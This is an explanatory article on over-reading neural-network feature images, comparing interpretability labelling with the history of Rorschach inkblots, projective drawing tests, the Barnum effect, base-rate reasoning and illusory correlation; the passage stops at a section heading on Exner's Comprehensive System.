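# Reading feature images without over-reading them: lessons from inkblot testing for neural network interpretability

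## What feature images are and why they can be over-read

A feature image is a picture that shows what one part of an artificial neural network responds to. Researchers make these pictures because training adjusts millions of numerical weights without producing any description of what they do. To learn what a part does, a researcher often collects the images that activate it most strongly and writes a short description, such as "dog snouts". This description is an interpretation, and some of its content may come from the researcher rather than the images.

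### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

An image network processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a block of numbers called activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal Distill, describes this block as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the picture and a third for channels. Each channel applies one detector at every position, and a neuron is that detector at a single position. A unit is any component whose activation a researcher can measure, whether a neuron, a whole channel, or a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons in a layer). A feature is the property of the input that a researcher thinks the unit responds to, such as "floppy ear" or "fur", and the researcher may be wrong.

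Some of these claims rest on a lot of evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. They drew artificial curves at many angles and measured the response. They rotated photographs until one unit stopped responding and the unit for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a replacement detector by hand and found that it behaved much like the original. Other units are hard to describe simply. One neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no property in common. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

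Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to pull these mixtures apart. An SAE is a small extra network that they train on the activations of the network under study. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied to images, the SAE turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f(x), and then rebuilds the original from it:

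f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's and b's are weights that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)). The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, S adds up the activity in the long list, and λ sets how strongly that activity is penalised. Only a few entries in the list are active for any one patch of an image. Each entry is a new unit, which researchers hope stands for one thing.

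Researchers have not settled whether it does. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites studies on both sides, and in its own experiments the established measures of SAE interpretability did not correlate with one another. Even if it does, an SAE only supplies a better candidate for naming, and someone still has to look at pictures and choose the name.

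### Synthesised images, photographs and heatmaps

One way to get a picture is to make it from scratch. The researcher starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the unit's activation, a procedure called activation maximisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

x* = argmax (a(x) − R(x))

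Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation on that image, R(x) is a penalty called the regulariser, and x* is the image with the highest score after subtracting the penalty. Without R, the method tends to produce fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classifies as a bell pepper, though no person could find one in it. So researchers choose an R that penalises whatever makes a picture look unnatural, such as extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

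With a regulariser, each step of the optimisation depends on both what the unit responds to and what the researcher thinks a picture should look like. A mild regulariser makes the image smoother, while a strong one can add whole objects. Some methods search only among images that a separately trained generator network can produce. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that such learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but warned that it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the network under study and which from the prior.

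Still, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) makes a good causal argument for synthesis: whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so a unit that responded to a watermark would yield a picture of a watermark. The essay adds a caveat about regularisation. A synthesised image can also be quite unrelated to how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), using networks they had built for the purpose.

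Researchers can avoid the regulariser by using photographs. They run a large collection through the network and keep the images that activate a unit most, commonly nine in a grid. But a photograph contains many things. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may respond to the bird or to the branch, and that nine images may show only one of several things that activate it.

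What a unit appears to respond to also depends on which collection of images is searched. Stevens and colleagues found an SAE unit in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, that responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana. They looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and found a unit that also responded to their Brazilian pictures. But when they searched ImageNet, a standard research collection, the photographs that activated this unit most were of lamps. If they had looked only at the pictures they chose with Brazil in mind, they would have labelled it a second "Brazil" unit.

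A heatmap goes some way towards settling the bird-or-branch question, since it colours the regions of a photograph according to the unit's activation there. It works less well in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between all of them, so that activity at one patch can depend on something elsewhere in the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe an SAE unit, "Despair", whose activation peaked on a bare stretch of floor. When they traced that activation back to the input, it led to some spilled pills, and the unit fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. They went through the first 100 SAE units of each layer by hand, a procedure they admit is subjective, and judged about 14 of the 100 in one late layer to be displaced in this way. ("Despair" is itself a reading.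 The measurements support "spilled pills with a frowning face".)

Even a heatmap that marks the right region doesn't show which property of that region the unit tracks. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) found pairs of SAE units that activate on nearly the same parts of the same photographs, where one unit tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is.

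### Nine photographs of dogs

Suppose a unit's grid consists of nine photographs, each showing a dog on grass with its head turned to the left. A reader could label the unit "dog", "fur", "snout", "outdoors" or "animal facing left". Each label fits all nine photographs, so the reader can't use the grid to choose between them. The reader could instead measure the unit's activations on new photographs for which the labels imply different results.

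| Label | A photograph on which only this label predicts strong activation |
|---|---|
| dog | a hairless dog on a tiled floor, seen from behind |
| fur | a fur coat on a hanger |
| snout | a close-up of a pig's snout, seen head-on in a barn |
| outdoors | an empty beach |
| animal facing left | a goldfish in a bowl, swimming to the left |

The list is not complete. The unit might need a dog and grass together, as the "Despair" unit needs both pills and a face.

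Real units make these alternatives more plausible. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. In the same network, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert synthesised an image for a unit that seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they changed the procedure to reward differences among several images, some of the new images had no eyes. One photograph that activated the unit showed a spoon similar to dog fur in colour and texture. They concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a unit whose activity correlates best with cats and which appears to detect left-pointing whiskers.

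Gu and colleagues measured how well a grid of a unit's most activating images predicts its response to new photographs. They gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. The two photographs were similar overall but differed sharply in activation, and guessing would score 50%. For SAE units from one vision model on a collection of bird photographs, a written description based on the most activating images gave 62.8% accuracy. The images themselves, with heatmaps, gave 66.3%. Adding photographs that activated the unit only weakly helped much more, raising accuracy to 73.0%. Such photographs help rule out explanations. For example, a picture of a dog on grass that doesn't activate the unit would count heavily against both "dog" and "outdoors". On ImageNet, where the photographs are more varied and the categories coarser,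 the written descriptions alone reached 74.1%. A person might do better or worse than the model on this task.

### Over-reading, reliability and validity

Over-reading means giving a unit a label that comes from the reader's expectations rather than from the unit's behaviour. Someone who writes "dog" under the grid of nine photographs has good evidence that the unit responds to something in them, but no evidence for choosing "dog" over "fur". They may choose "dog" because whole animals come to mind sooner than textures, or because they know that the network had to learn dog breeds. An over-read label can still turn out to be true, as a guess can.

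Validity is how far a reading is correct about the thing it describes. Reliability is how far repeated or independent readings of the same thing give the same result. It is tempting to take reliability as a sign of validity, and it is a weak one. Ten readers could look at the first synthesised image of the fur unit and all write "dog head". They would agree perfectly and all be wrong, because they looked at the same misleading picture with the same expectations. Disagreement carries more information, since readers whose labels contradict each other cannot all be right. (Geirhos and colleagues use "unreliable" in a different sense. They apply it to a method of making images, when someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant data.)

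A base rate is how common something is before you look at evidence about a particular case. Suppose a layer has 20 dog detectors and 100 fur detectors. Every dog detector produces a grid full of dogs, and so do 30 of the fur detectors, because the image collection contains so many photographs of dogs. A reader who labels all 50 of these grids "dog" will be right 40% of the time, however clearly the dogs appear. Such a collection is realistic, since about a hundred of the thousand categories that ImageNet classifiers must tell apart are kinds of dog. Dogs will therefore appear in the grids of many units that aren't specific to dogs.

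### The comparison with inkblots

Psychologists have long experience of reading ambiguous material through projective tests, in which a person interprets or produces such material. The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published the best-known of these tests in 1921. In it, a person describes what ten symmetrical inkblots look like.

In *Interpreting Deep Learning*, Charles (2018) likened the interpretation of deep networks to a Rorschach test, and printed a diagram of a network beside an inkblot. He had noticed that researchers with a background in physics offered interpretations from physics, while those known for work on wavelets found wavelets, and the supply of interpretations seemed limitless. He was writing about mathematical theories of deep networks, not feature images, so applying his comparison to feature images requires care about who corresponds to whom.

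A Rorschach test involves two acts of interpretation. The person tested looks at a blot and says, for instance, "a bat", and the clinician then decides what the answer reveals about that person. A researcher reading a feature image is mostly in the clinician's position. The clinician can be wrong because the person has actual traits that the diagnosis may not match, whereas "a bat" can't be wrong in that way because the blot is not a picture of anything. Similarly, the unit has an actual pattern of behaviour, and the researcher's label may not match it. The feature image is evidence of that behaviour, as the answer "a bat" is supposed to be evidence about the person. The researcher is also a little like the person tested, because someone has to see a snout in a swirl of synthesised texture before concluding that the unit detects snouts. Expectation can influence both steps.

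Interpreting a network differs from inkblot testing in several ways, nearly all of which favor the researcher. A clinician has a few dozen answers from a person who may be tired or guarded. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many images as they like, without noise, and that colleagues elsewhere can study exactly the same neurons. A researcher who suspects that a neuron detects dogs can test it on pictures of a hairless dog and a fur coat within minutes to see whether it responds to fur instead.

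Researchers can also test a label by intervening on the network, whereas a clinician can't switch off a suspected trait to see what happens. Stevens and colleagues change one entry in the SAE's list, rebuild the activations, add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and compare the network's output before and after. When they altered units they had labelled as bird markings, the network's choice of species changed as the labels predicted. But the technique has its own errors. Gu and colleagues turn a unit up or down and convert the result back into an image, which someone must then interpret. They found that for individual SAE units, the response moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

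Finally, researchers can make null images at will. These are feature images made in the usual way from something known to carry no learned feature, such as a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) stresses how easy such comparison systems are to build. If readers label null images confidently, their confidence about real units is correspondingly weaker evidence that those labels are right.

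In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Methods based on single neurons were one of their two case studies.

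## 1921 to 1969: inkblots, drawings and the signs clinicians thought they saw

### Ten cards and the projective hypothesis

Hermann Rorschach made his inkblots by dripping ink onto paper and folding it in half, so the two sides of each blot mirror each other. He had 15 by 1918 and tried them on his patients. He published ten cards in 1921. Five are black and grey, two add red, and three are in several colours. The examiner shows them one at a time and asks, "What might this be?"

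Rorschach was interested mainly in how people arrived at an answer. *The Legacy of Hermann Rorschach and His Inkblots* describes what he scored: whether the person had used the whole blot, a prominent detail or a small one, whether shape or colour had suggested the image, and whether the person saw anything moving. According to a scornful essay in The New York Review of Books, he thought people who concentrated on details were pedants or grumblers, and people who interpreted the white spaces were probably troublemakers. If someone hesitated before the coloured cards, he diagnosed "color shock" and inferred that the person repressed emotion.

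Rorschach died in 1922, when few people outside a small Swiss circle used his method. The biographical article *Hermann Rorschach* recounts that the method began to spread through Europe and the United States about ten years later, and that its followers founded a Rorschach Institute in 1939. That year the American social scientist Lawrence K. Frank set out the reasoning behind what psychologists now call the projective hypothesis. Most things people look at have a settled meaning, so two people who see a chair will both say "chair" and reveal little about themselves. Because an inkblot has no settled meaning, any order a person finds in it must come from that person. Frank argued that the answers would therefore reveal needs, fears and habits of thought that the person might be unable or unwilling to describe.

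But even if an answer comes from the person, it might come from almost anything about them. Someone might say "a bat" because of a lifelong fear, because they saw a bat the evening before, or because the card looks quite like a bat. The hypothesis gives a reason to think that answers carry information about personality, but it doesn't explain how to interpret them.

*Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956) describes how clinicians usually interpreted test results. They looked over the results, recalled what each was supposed to mean, thought of similar patients and of research they had read, and combined all this in their heads into a description of the patient. Meehl called this the rule-of-thumb method because it had few explicit rules. Clinicians read drawings in much the same way. In the Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949, a person draws human figures and the clinician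 looks for signs such as a large head or strange eyes.

Clinicians worked this way partly because a questionnaire collects only what people know about themselves and are willing to admit. Wiggins (2003), in *Paradigms of Personality Assessment*, opens his chapter on the psychodynamic approach with Freud's remark that consciousness gives us as imperfect a picture of the unconscious as our sense organs give us of the external world. On that view, it makes little sense to rely on asking people directly. It is also hard to tell which response to an inkblot would make a good impression, so a guarded person may reveal more.

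Defenders could accept that the tests were crude and still want to keep them. *Objective Evaluation of Personality Tests*, an article in the American Journal of Psychiatry, compares them to the thermometer. If scientists had abandoned the thermometer too early, they would not have discovered what else, besides temperature, makes people feel warm. This is a fair argument for patience with an imperfect instrument, but patience made sense for the thermometer because anyone could put it in melting ice and see whether it gave the same reading as last time.

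Several studies from the 1930s and 1940s did report fairly high validity when they tested whether trained clinicians' readings of projective tests could be matched to other information about the same people. In everyday practice, though, a clinician could do a much easier check by asking the patient whether the description was right.

### One personality sketch for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) showed how little that check was worth. Bertram Forer, who worked at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles, told his introductory psychology class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a form covering topics such as hobbies, reading and ambitions. He interpreted it much as clinicians interpreted projective tests. The students asked to take it, and 39 filled it in. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it.

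All 39 sketches were identical. Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from an astrology book sold at a news-stand. One read, "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Another was that the students were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

The students rated how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The average was 4.26, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. They also marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar on their own sheet, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing.

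The students also rated the test itself, and only one gave it less than a 4. Forer found no significant relation between these ratings and the number of statements a student had accepted. The most sceptical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. A moderate amount of agreement seems to have been enough to convince the students that the test worked, even when they objected to particular statements.

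Forer explained the result by arguing that nearly everyone has nearly every psychological trait, but in different amounts. Telling someone that they are self-critical is therefore true but uninformative unless the statement says how self-critical they are. A student who sees only one sketch cannot notice this, because they don't know how well the sketch fits other people. Fewer students accepted the more specific or less flattering statements. While 38 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

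Forer tested only one class of his own students, who presumably trusted him, and he had made the test himself. He also gave nobody a sketch based on their answers, so we don't know whether one would have scored higher. His main point holds either way, because a sketch unrelated to the students' answers scored 4.26 out of 5. A clinician whose patients are equally pleased can't tell from their approval whether the test works. Forer wanted clinicians to confirm predictions that differ from one client to the next.

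Labels for units in a neural network can have the same fault. If a reader writes "texture" under a grid of photographs, the label will fit, but it would also fit most other grids. One way to check a label is to show a second reader several grids and ask which ones it describes.

Meehl called this kind of success the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum, and credited his colleague Donald Paterson with the comparison. He had in mind reports that told a psychiatric clinic its patient had trouble relating emotionally to others, which is true of most psychiatric patients. He also noticed that such statements can hide errors in riskier ones. If a report makes nine claims that are true of nearly every patient and one specific claim that is wrong, it will look 90% accurate, even though the wrong claim is the only one that anybody needed the test for.

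### Rare conditions and Bayes' rule

Forer's statements succeeded because they described very common things, but tests run into a different problem when a condition is very rare. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is useful only if it leads to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. They complained that nobody could tell whether most tests in the clinical literature met this standard, because the published studies almost never gave the base rates.

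The argument rests on Bayes' rule, a formula for working backwards from a sign to its cause. Write C for having a condition and S for showing the sign. The probability that a person with the sign has the condition is

P(C | S) = P(S | C) P(C) / [P(S | C) P(C) + P(S | not C) P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the base rate, P(S | C) is the share of people with the condition who show the sign, and P(S | not C) is the false alarm rate, the share of people without the condition who show the sign. The top of the fraction is the share of all people who have both the condition and the sign. The bottom is the share who have the sign, with or without the condition.

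Suppose a sign appears in 80% of people with a condition and 10% of people without it, and 2% of patients have the condition. Among 1,000 patients, the numbers are as follows.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Sign absent | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 patients with the sign, 16 have the condition, or about 14%. The sign is fairly good by ordinary standards, but a clinician who diagnoses the condition whenever the sign appears will be wrong about six times out of seven. This is because the low false alarm rate applies to the 980 people without the condition, while the 80% detection rate applies to only the 20 who have it.

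A clinician who followed the sign would make 102 mistakes (4 missed cases and 98 false alarms), while one who ignored it and declared everyone healthy would make 20. Meehl and Rosen's most surprising result was that a valid test can increase errors in this way.

In his 1956 paper Meehl gave a simple condition for when a positive sign is more likely to be right than wrong:

P(C) / P(not C) > P(S | not C) / P(S | C)

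In the example, the left side is about 0.02 and the right side is 0.125, so the inequality does not hold. With the same 80% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1.6% for a positive sign to be right more often than wrong. For a rare condition, the same inequality also determines whether following the sign reduces the total number of errors.

When a disorder is uncommon, a test revised to catch more cases can make more mistakes overall. Meehl imagined someone improving an index of schizophrenia so that it caught an extra 20% of schizophrenic patients and wrongly flagged only an extra 5% of the others. Among 1,000 patients at a clinic where a tenth are schizophrenic, the new version would catch 20 more of those with schizophrenia and wrongly flag 45 more of those without it. His most extreme case was a real clinic that had treated about 5,000 outpatients over eight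 years without a single suicide. He doubted the value of any time its psychologists had spent looking for signs of suicide in Rorschach answers.

These calculations treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, as Meehl acknowledged in a footnote. If missing a case is far worse, a sign that increases the total number of errors may still be worth using. The sign in the table raises the probability of the condition from 2% to 14%, which could be a good reason to examine someone further, though not to diagnose them.

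Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake the probability of the sign given the condition for the probability of the condition given the sign. In the table, those two probabilities are 80% and 14%. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) later tested their observation. The reader in the previous section who labelled all 50 grids of dogs "dog" would be making the same mistake.

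### The Chapmans' experiments

All of this assumes that the condition makes the sign more likely. Researchers had tested that assumption for many of the signs clinicians looked for in drawings, and had found no connection between the sign and the condition. Clinicians kept using the signs, and many said they had seen them work.

The American psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman thought that people might see such connections whether or not they were there. They called this illusory correlation. An observer reports that two kinds of event go together when they are unrelated, less closely related than reported, or related in the opposite direction. The encyclopedia entry *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes the experiments.

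In their 1967 study the Chapmans asked clinicians which features of a Draw-a-Person drawing went with which symptoms. The clinicians agreed strongly, with 91% saying that odd eyes indicated suspiciousness and 82% that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence (or concern about intelligence, according to another account of the study). The test's manuals listed similar pairs, although many earlier studies had contradicted them.

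The Chapmans then showed a series of drawings to students who did not know the test. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so no feature went with any symptom. When the students said which features they had seen with which symptoms, they still reported the same signs as the clinicians. They said that suspicious men drew odd eyes and that men worried about their manliness drew broad shoulders.

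The students saw each drawing for only 30 seconds, but haste doesn't seem to explain the effect. It was just as strong when the Chapmans showed the whole series once a day for three days, and no weaker when students could look at each drawing for as long as they liked.

The students probably drew these links from everyday associations, since people speak of suspicious eyes and connect heads with brains. They had no clinical experience to learn from, and the links weren't in the drawings. The similarity between the two groups' answers made the Chapmans suspect that clinicians had acquired their signs in the same way, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Still, the clinicians' agreement was poor evidence for the signs, since people with no relevant experience reached the same conclusions.

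In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with Rorschach answers. They chose homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder and which some clinicians believed they could detect from inkblots. A large majority of the clinicians they surveyed endorsed signs such as mentions of feminine clothing or genitals. Students again looked at answers alongside statements about the people who had given them. The answers and statements were unrelated, but the students again reported the signs that clinicians had endorsed.

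There was already good reason to doubt that clinicians could identify gay men from their Rorschach answers. In *The adjustment of the male overt homosexual*, Hooker (1957) gave experts the answers of homosexual and heterosexual men without saying which were which, because she thought it unrealistic to expect clinicians to set aside their theories if they knew. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psych Today*, the experts did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The signs in drawings were no more reliable. Blair's (1972) review describes one study in which 92% of homosexual men drew a male figure first, another in which they tended to draw a female figure first, and a third that found no difference between homosexual and heterosexual men. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its manual of disorders in 1973.

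### The four-cell table

To judge whether odd eyes go with suspiciousness, a clinician needs to know about four groups of people. Suppose 100 people make drawings, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Odd eyes | A: 24 | B: 36 |
| Ordinary eyes | C: 16 | D: 24 |

A simple measure of association compares the two rows:

A / (A + B) − C / (C + D) = 24/60 − 16/40 = 0

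Of the people who drew odd eyes, 40% are suspicious, the same share as among those who drew ordinary eyes, so the eyes are useless as a sign of suspiciousness. But a clinician who had seen all these people could truthfully recall two dozen suspicious patients who drew odd eyes, and that would feel like a lot of experience.

According to Watts and colleagues, people rely mostly on cell A when they judge whether two things are related. Cases in which both things happen are memorable and confirm what the person expected. Cases in which neither happens are hard to remember, and few clinicians would remember a trusting patient who drew ordinary eyes. Yet the 24 cases in cell A can't show whether the two things are related without the other three numbers. If cell C contained 4 people rather than 16, and cell D 36 rather than 24, the same 24 cases would be part of a strong association.

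King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, list several processes besides memory that probably contribute. People may look only for the connection that the association between two ideas suggests, and never consider the alternatives. They can then interpret an ambiguous drawing to fit that connection, for example by deciding that a slightly uneven pair of eyes is odd because they know the man is suspicious. They may also give more weight to the cases that fit.

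Emotion can have a similar effect to word association. Watts and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Tomarken, Mineka and Cook, who showed women pictures of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers, each followed by an electric shock, a tone or nothing. Each outcome followed each kind of picture equally often, but women who were very afraid of the animals overestimated how often a shock had followed the animal pictures.

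The problem can be worse with feature images, because the evidence itself covers only one row of the table. A grid of the photographs that most strongly activate a unit contains only cases in which the unit was active. The reader can see whether those photographs contain dogs, but even with great care and an excellent memory cannot tell from the grid how many photographs of dogs left the unit inactive. This probably partly explains why, in the experiment by Gu and colleagues in the previous section, an AI model predicted a unit's behaviour better after it had also seen photographs that activated the unit weakly.

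### Experience and real correlations

In 1976 Dowling and Graham tested whether professional training protects people from this error. They used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that psychologists score by fixed rules. Its users had replaced the names of its scales, such as "Depression", with numbers, partly to stop the names from influencing interpretation. Dowling and Graham suspected that many clinicians still thought in terms of the names.

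They paired the name of a scale with statements about behaviour, for example that a person slept whenever possible. Each of the ten statements seemed to fit a particular scale, but it appeared with that scale no more often than with the others. Undergraduates reported a connection for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI reported one for nine.

This suggests that training can give people more associations to be misled by. But the difference was small, the groups also differed in age and education, and neither group consisted of practising clinicians. It is safer to conclude that knowing the test did not prevent the error. The result also extends the Chapmans' finding beyond inkblots and drawings to a test whose scoring requires no judgement.

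Another doubt about the Chapmans' method is that students who are asked to find connections may feel they ought to report some. If they saw none, they might report whatever sounds plausible, and the experiments would then show how people guess rather than what they see. King and Koehler tested this using graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting.

King and Koehler collected 40 samples of handwriting, all of the same recipe, and paired each with an invented personality profile. In their first experiment the pairing was random. They made two versions of the materials, with every personality score reversed in one of them, so that any accidental correlation pointed in opposite directions. The 78 students, who did not know graphology's claims, studied one version or the other for 15 minutes and then judged how strongly each feature of handwriting went with each trait. They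 reported that large writing went with egotism and fast writing with impulsiveness, as graphologists say. The judgements of the two groups agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83.

A separate group of 80 students had rated how similar the words were in meaning, without knowing that the study involved handwriting. Their ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the average judgements, so much of what the first group thought they had learned from the handwriting could have come from the meanings of the words alone.

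In the second experiment, King and Koehler built four nearly perfect correlations, of 0.95 or more, into the material they showed 58 new students, so the students had real patterns to report and didn't need to guess. For each student, two of the correlations agreed with graphologists' claims and two directly contradicted them.

When the materials linked large writing to egotism, students rated the connection at 2.03 out of a maximum of 4, but they rated an equally strong link to modesty at only 0.45. Other materials showed fast writers as almost always cautious, with a correlation of 0.98. Students who saw these reported the opposite, as they had expected, and rated fast writers as impulsive by an average of 1.55.

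Speed was an unusual case. The words for speed and impulsiveness were the most strongly associated pair in the study, and King and Koehler point out that speed is hard to judge from a finished page, so the students could decide that writing looked fast because its author was impulsive. For other features, they mostly got the direction of the relationship right but underestimated its strength. Expectation distorted the students' judgements most where the material was most ambiguous, which should worry anyone who reads synthesised feature images. A reader who already believes that a layer contains animal detectors may see animals that aren't there and miss the regular pattern in the image.

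In the studies King and Koehler summarise, judges who measured objective features of handwriting, such as slant, agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.85. Graphologists agreed less about what the features meant, at 0.42. People with no training reached 0.30 on the same task, which suggests that much of the graphologists' agreement came from associations that untrained people also make. The best case King and Koehler could find for graphology's validity was a correlation of 0.12 between graphologists' inferences and actual personality, which is too small to be of practical use.

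### Warnings, training and fixed rules

Researchers know little about how to prevent illusory correlation. Telling people about a bias and asking them to avoid it has largely failed with hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one had expected an outcome all along. Watts and colleagues knew of no comparable research on illusory correlation. King and Koehler warned their students that some or all of the handwriting features might have nothing to do with personality, and told them to rely only on the samples. The students saw the false connections anyway. Because every student received the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped a little.

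More specific training may do better. Watts and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo found that illusory correlations became weaker when people understood the conditions in which they tend to misjudge a relationship. The psychologist Hal Arkes suggested in 1981 that people deliberately weigh the base rate against the evidence from the sign, which would push them to use all four cells. When Watts and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested Arkes's technique.

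Meehl preferred to replace the clinician's judgement with what he called the cookbook method, in which a clerk would look up a pattern of test scores in a table and copy out the matching description. He had earlier reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and the results strongly favoured the statistical ones. Charles Halbower had just completed a thesis at Minnesota in which he built a small cookbook for four patterns of MMPI scores.

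Fixed rules make readings consistent, but the accuracy of those readings depends on where the rules come from. Halbower based his descriptions on data about patients with each pattern. The Draw-a-Person manuals also gave clinicians rules, such as reading odd eyes as a sign of suspicion.

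## 1961 to 2000: scoring systems and the dispute over agreement between scorers

By the 1950s American psychologists were following at least five different sets of rules for interpreting inkblots. Rorschach had died within a year of publishing his cards, and nobody else had the authority to settle arguments about how to use them. Samuel Beck kept close to Rorschach's own procedure and wanted research to justify any change. Bruno Klopfer trusted the clinician's judgement more and added many new codes. Marguerite Hertz, Zygmunt Piotrowski and David Rapaport also built their own systems.

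All five systems used the same ten cards, but a finding from one might not hold in another. Rapaport's examiners, for example, asked people about their answers right after each card, so by the second card a person had some idea of what interested the examiner. Such differences could make results hard to interpret decades later. In 1987 two researchers tested an index meant to identify people at risk of suicide, and it identified only 1 of 50 patients who had killed themselves. But the examiners had used Rapaport's procedure, and the index was part of a system with a different procedure. Partly for that reason, Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal did not treat the result as final in *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach* (1996), although they too doubted the index.

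### From an answer to a score

A scoring system contains rules for giving the test, coding each answer and calculating scores from the codes. The codes cover where on the blot the person saw something (location), which properties of the blot suggested it, such as shape, colour or shading (determinants), and what the person saw (content). Suppose someone looks at a coloured card and says, "It's an abstract painting, all blurry reds and dark patches." A scorer might write "Wv CF.YFo Art", an example from *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System* (Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues, 2002).

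| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | the person used the whole blot |
| v | the object has no definite shape |
| CF | colour suggested it, with shape secondary |
| YF | shading suggested it, with shape secondary |
| o | the object fits the blot in an ordinary way |
| Art | the content is a work of art |

For each answer, the scorer must also decide whether any of 52 other categories apply. A protocol, the written record of one person's answers, usually contains about twenty of them, so scoring it takes more than a thousand small decisions.

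The scorer then adds up the codes and combines the totals by formula. One such formula is the Egocentricity Index, which uses "reflections" (trees mirrored in a lake) and "pairs" (two bears):

Egocentricity Index = (3 × reflections + pairs) / R

R is the number of answers. Someone who gives 20 answers, with one reflection and five pairs, scores 8/20, or 0.40. Anyone who starts from the same codes gets the same number, so a clinician's expectations don't affect this step. They can still affect the coding and the interpretation of the number.

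### Fourteen answers or twenty-eight

Rorschach let people give as many answers as they liked. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) compares a client who gives 14 answers with one who gives 28. The second client has twice as many chances to mention something aggressive or morbid, and a clinician may take such an answer as a sign of an aggressive personality or of depression.

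Suppose that each answer has a 5% chance of being morbid, whoever gives it. The chance of at least one morbid answer among R answers is

1 − 0.95^R

This is 51% for the client with 14 answers and 76% for the client with 28. A clinician who watches for a single morbid answer will therefore tend to find the talkative client more disturbed, although the two are equally morbid. People with more education and higher intelligence tend to give more answers, so they can look less healthy as a group for the same reason.

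The effect is large enough to matter with real patients. In 1993 the psychologist Gregory Meyer measured how strongly several inkblot indexes correlated with the number of answers psychiatric patients gave. The correlations ranged from 0.25 for an index of suicide risk to 0.60 for an index of hypervigilance, a state of constant watchfulness.

Wayne Holtzman, a psychologist in Texas, had already removed the problem in 1961 by replacing the cards. His Holtzman Inkblot Technique has 45 blots, and the person gives exactly one answer to each, so everyone has the same number of chances to show any sign. He also made a second set of 45 blots so that an examiner could retest someone without showing them pictures they remembered. Scorers rate the answers on 22 variables, mostly with short numerical scales. For location, 0 means the whole blot, 1 a large area and 2 a smaller one.

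Researchers reported high reliability for these scores in many studies, and Lilienfeld and colleagues, who are critical of most projective tests, call the technique's research base admirable. Clinicians largely ignored the technique. They had years of experience with Rorschach's ten cards, and little of it carried over to Holtzman's blots.

### Exner's Comprehensive System

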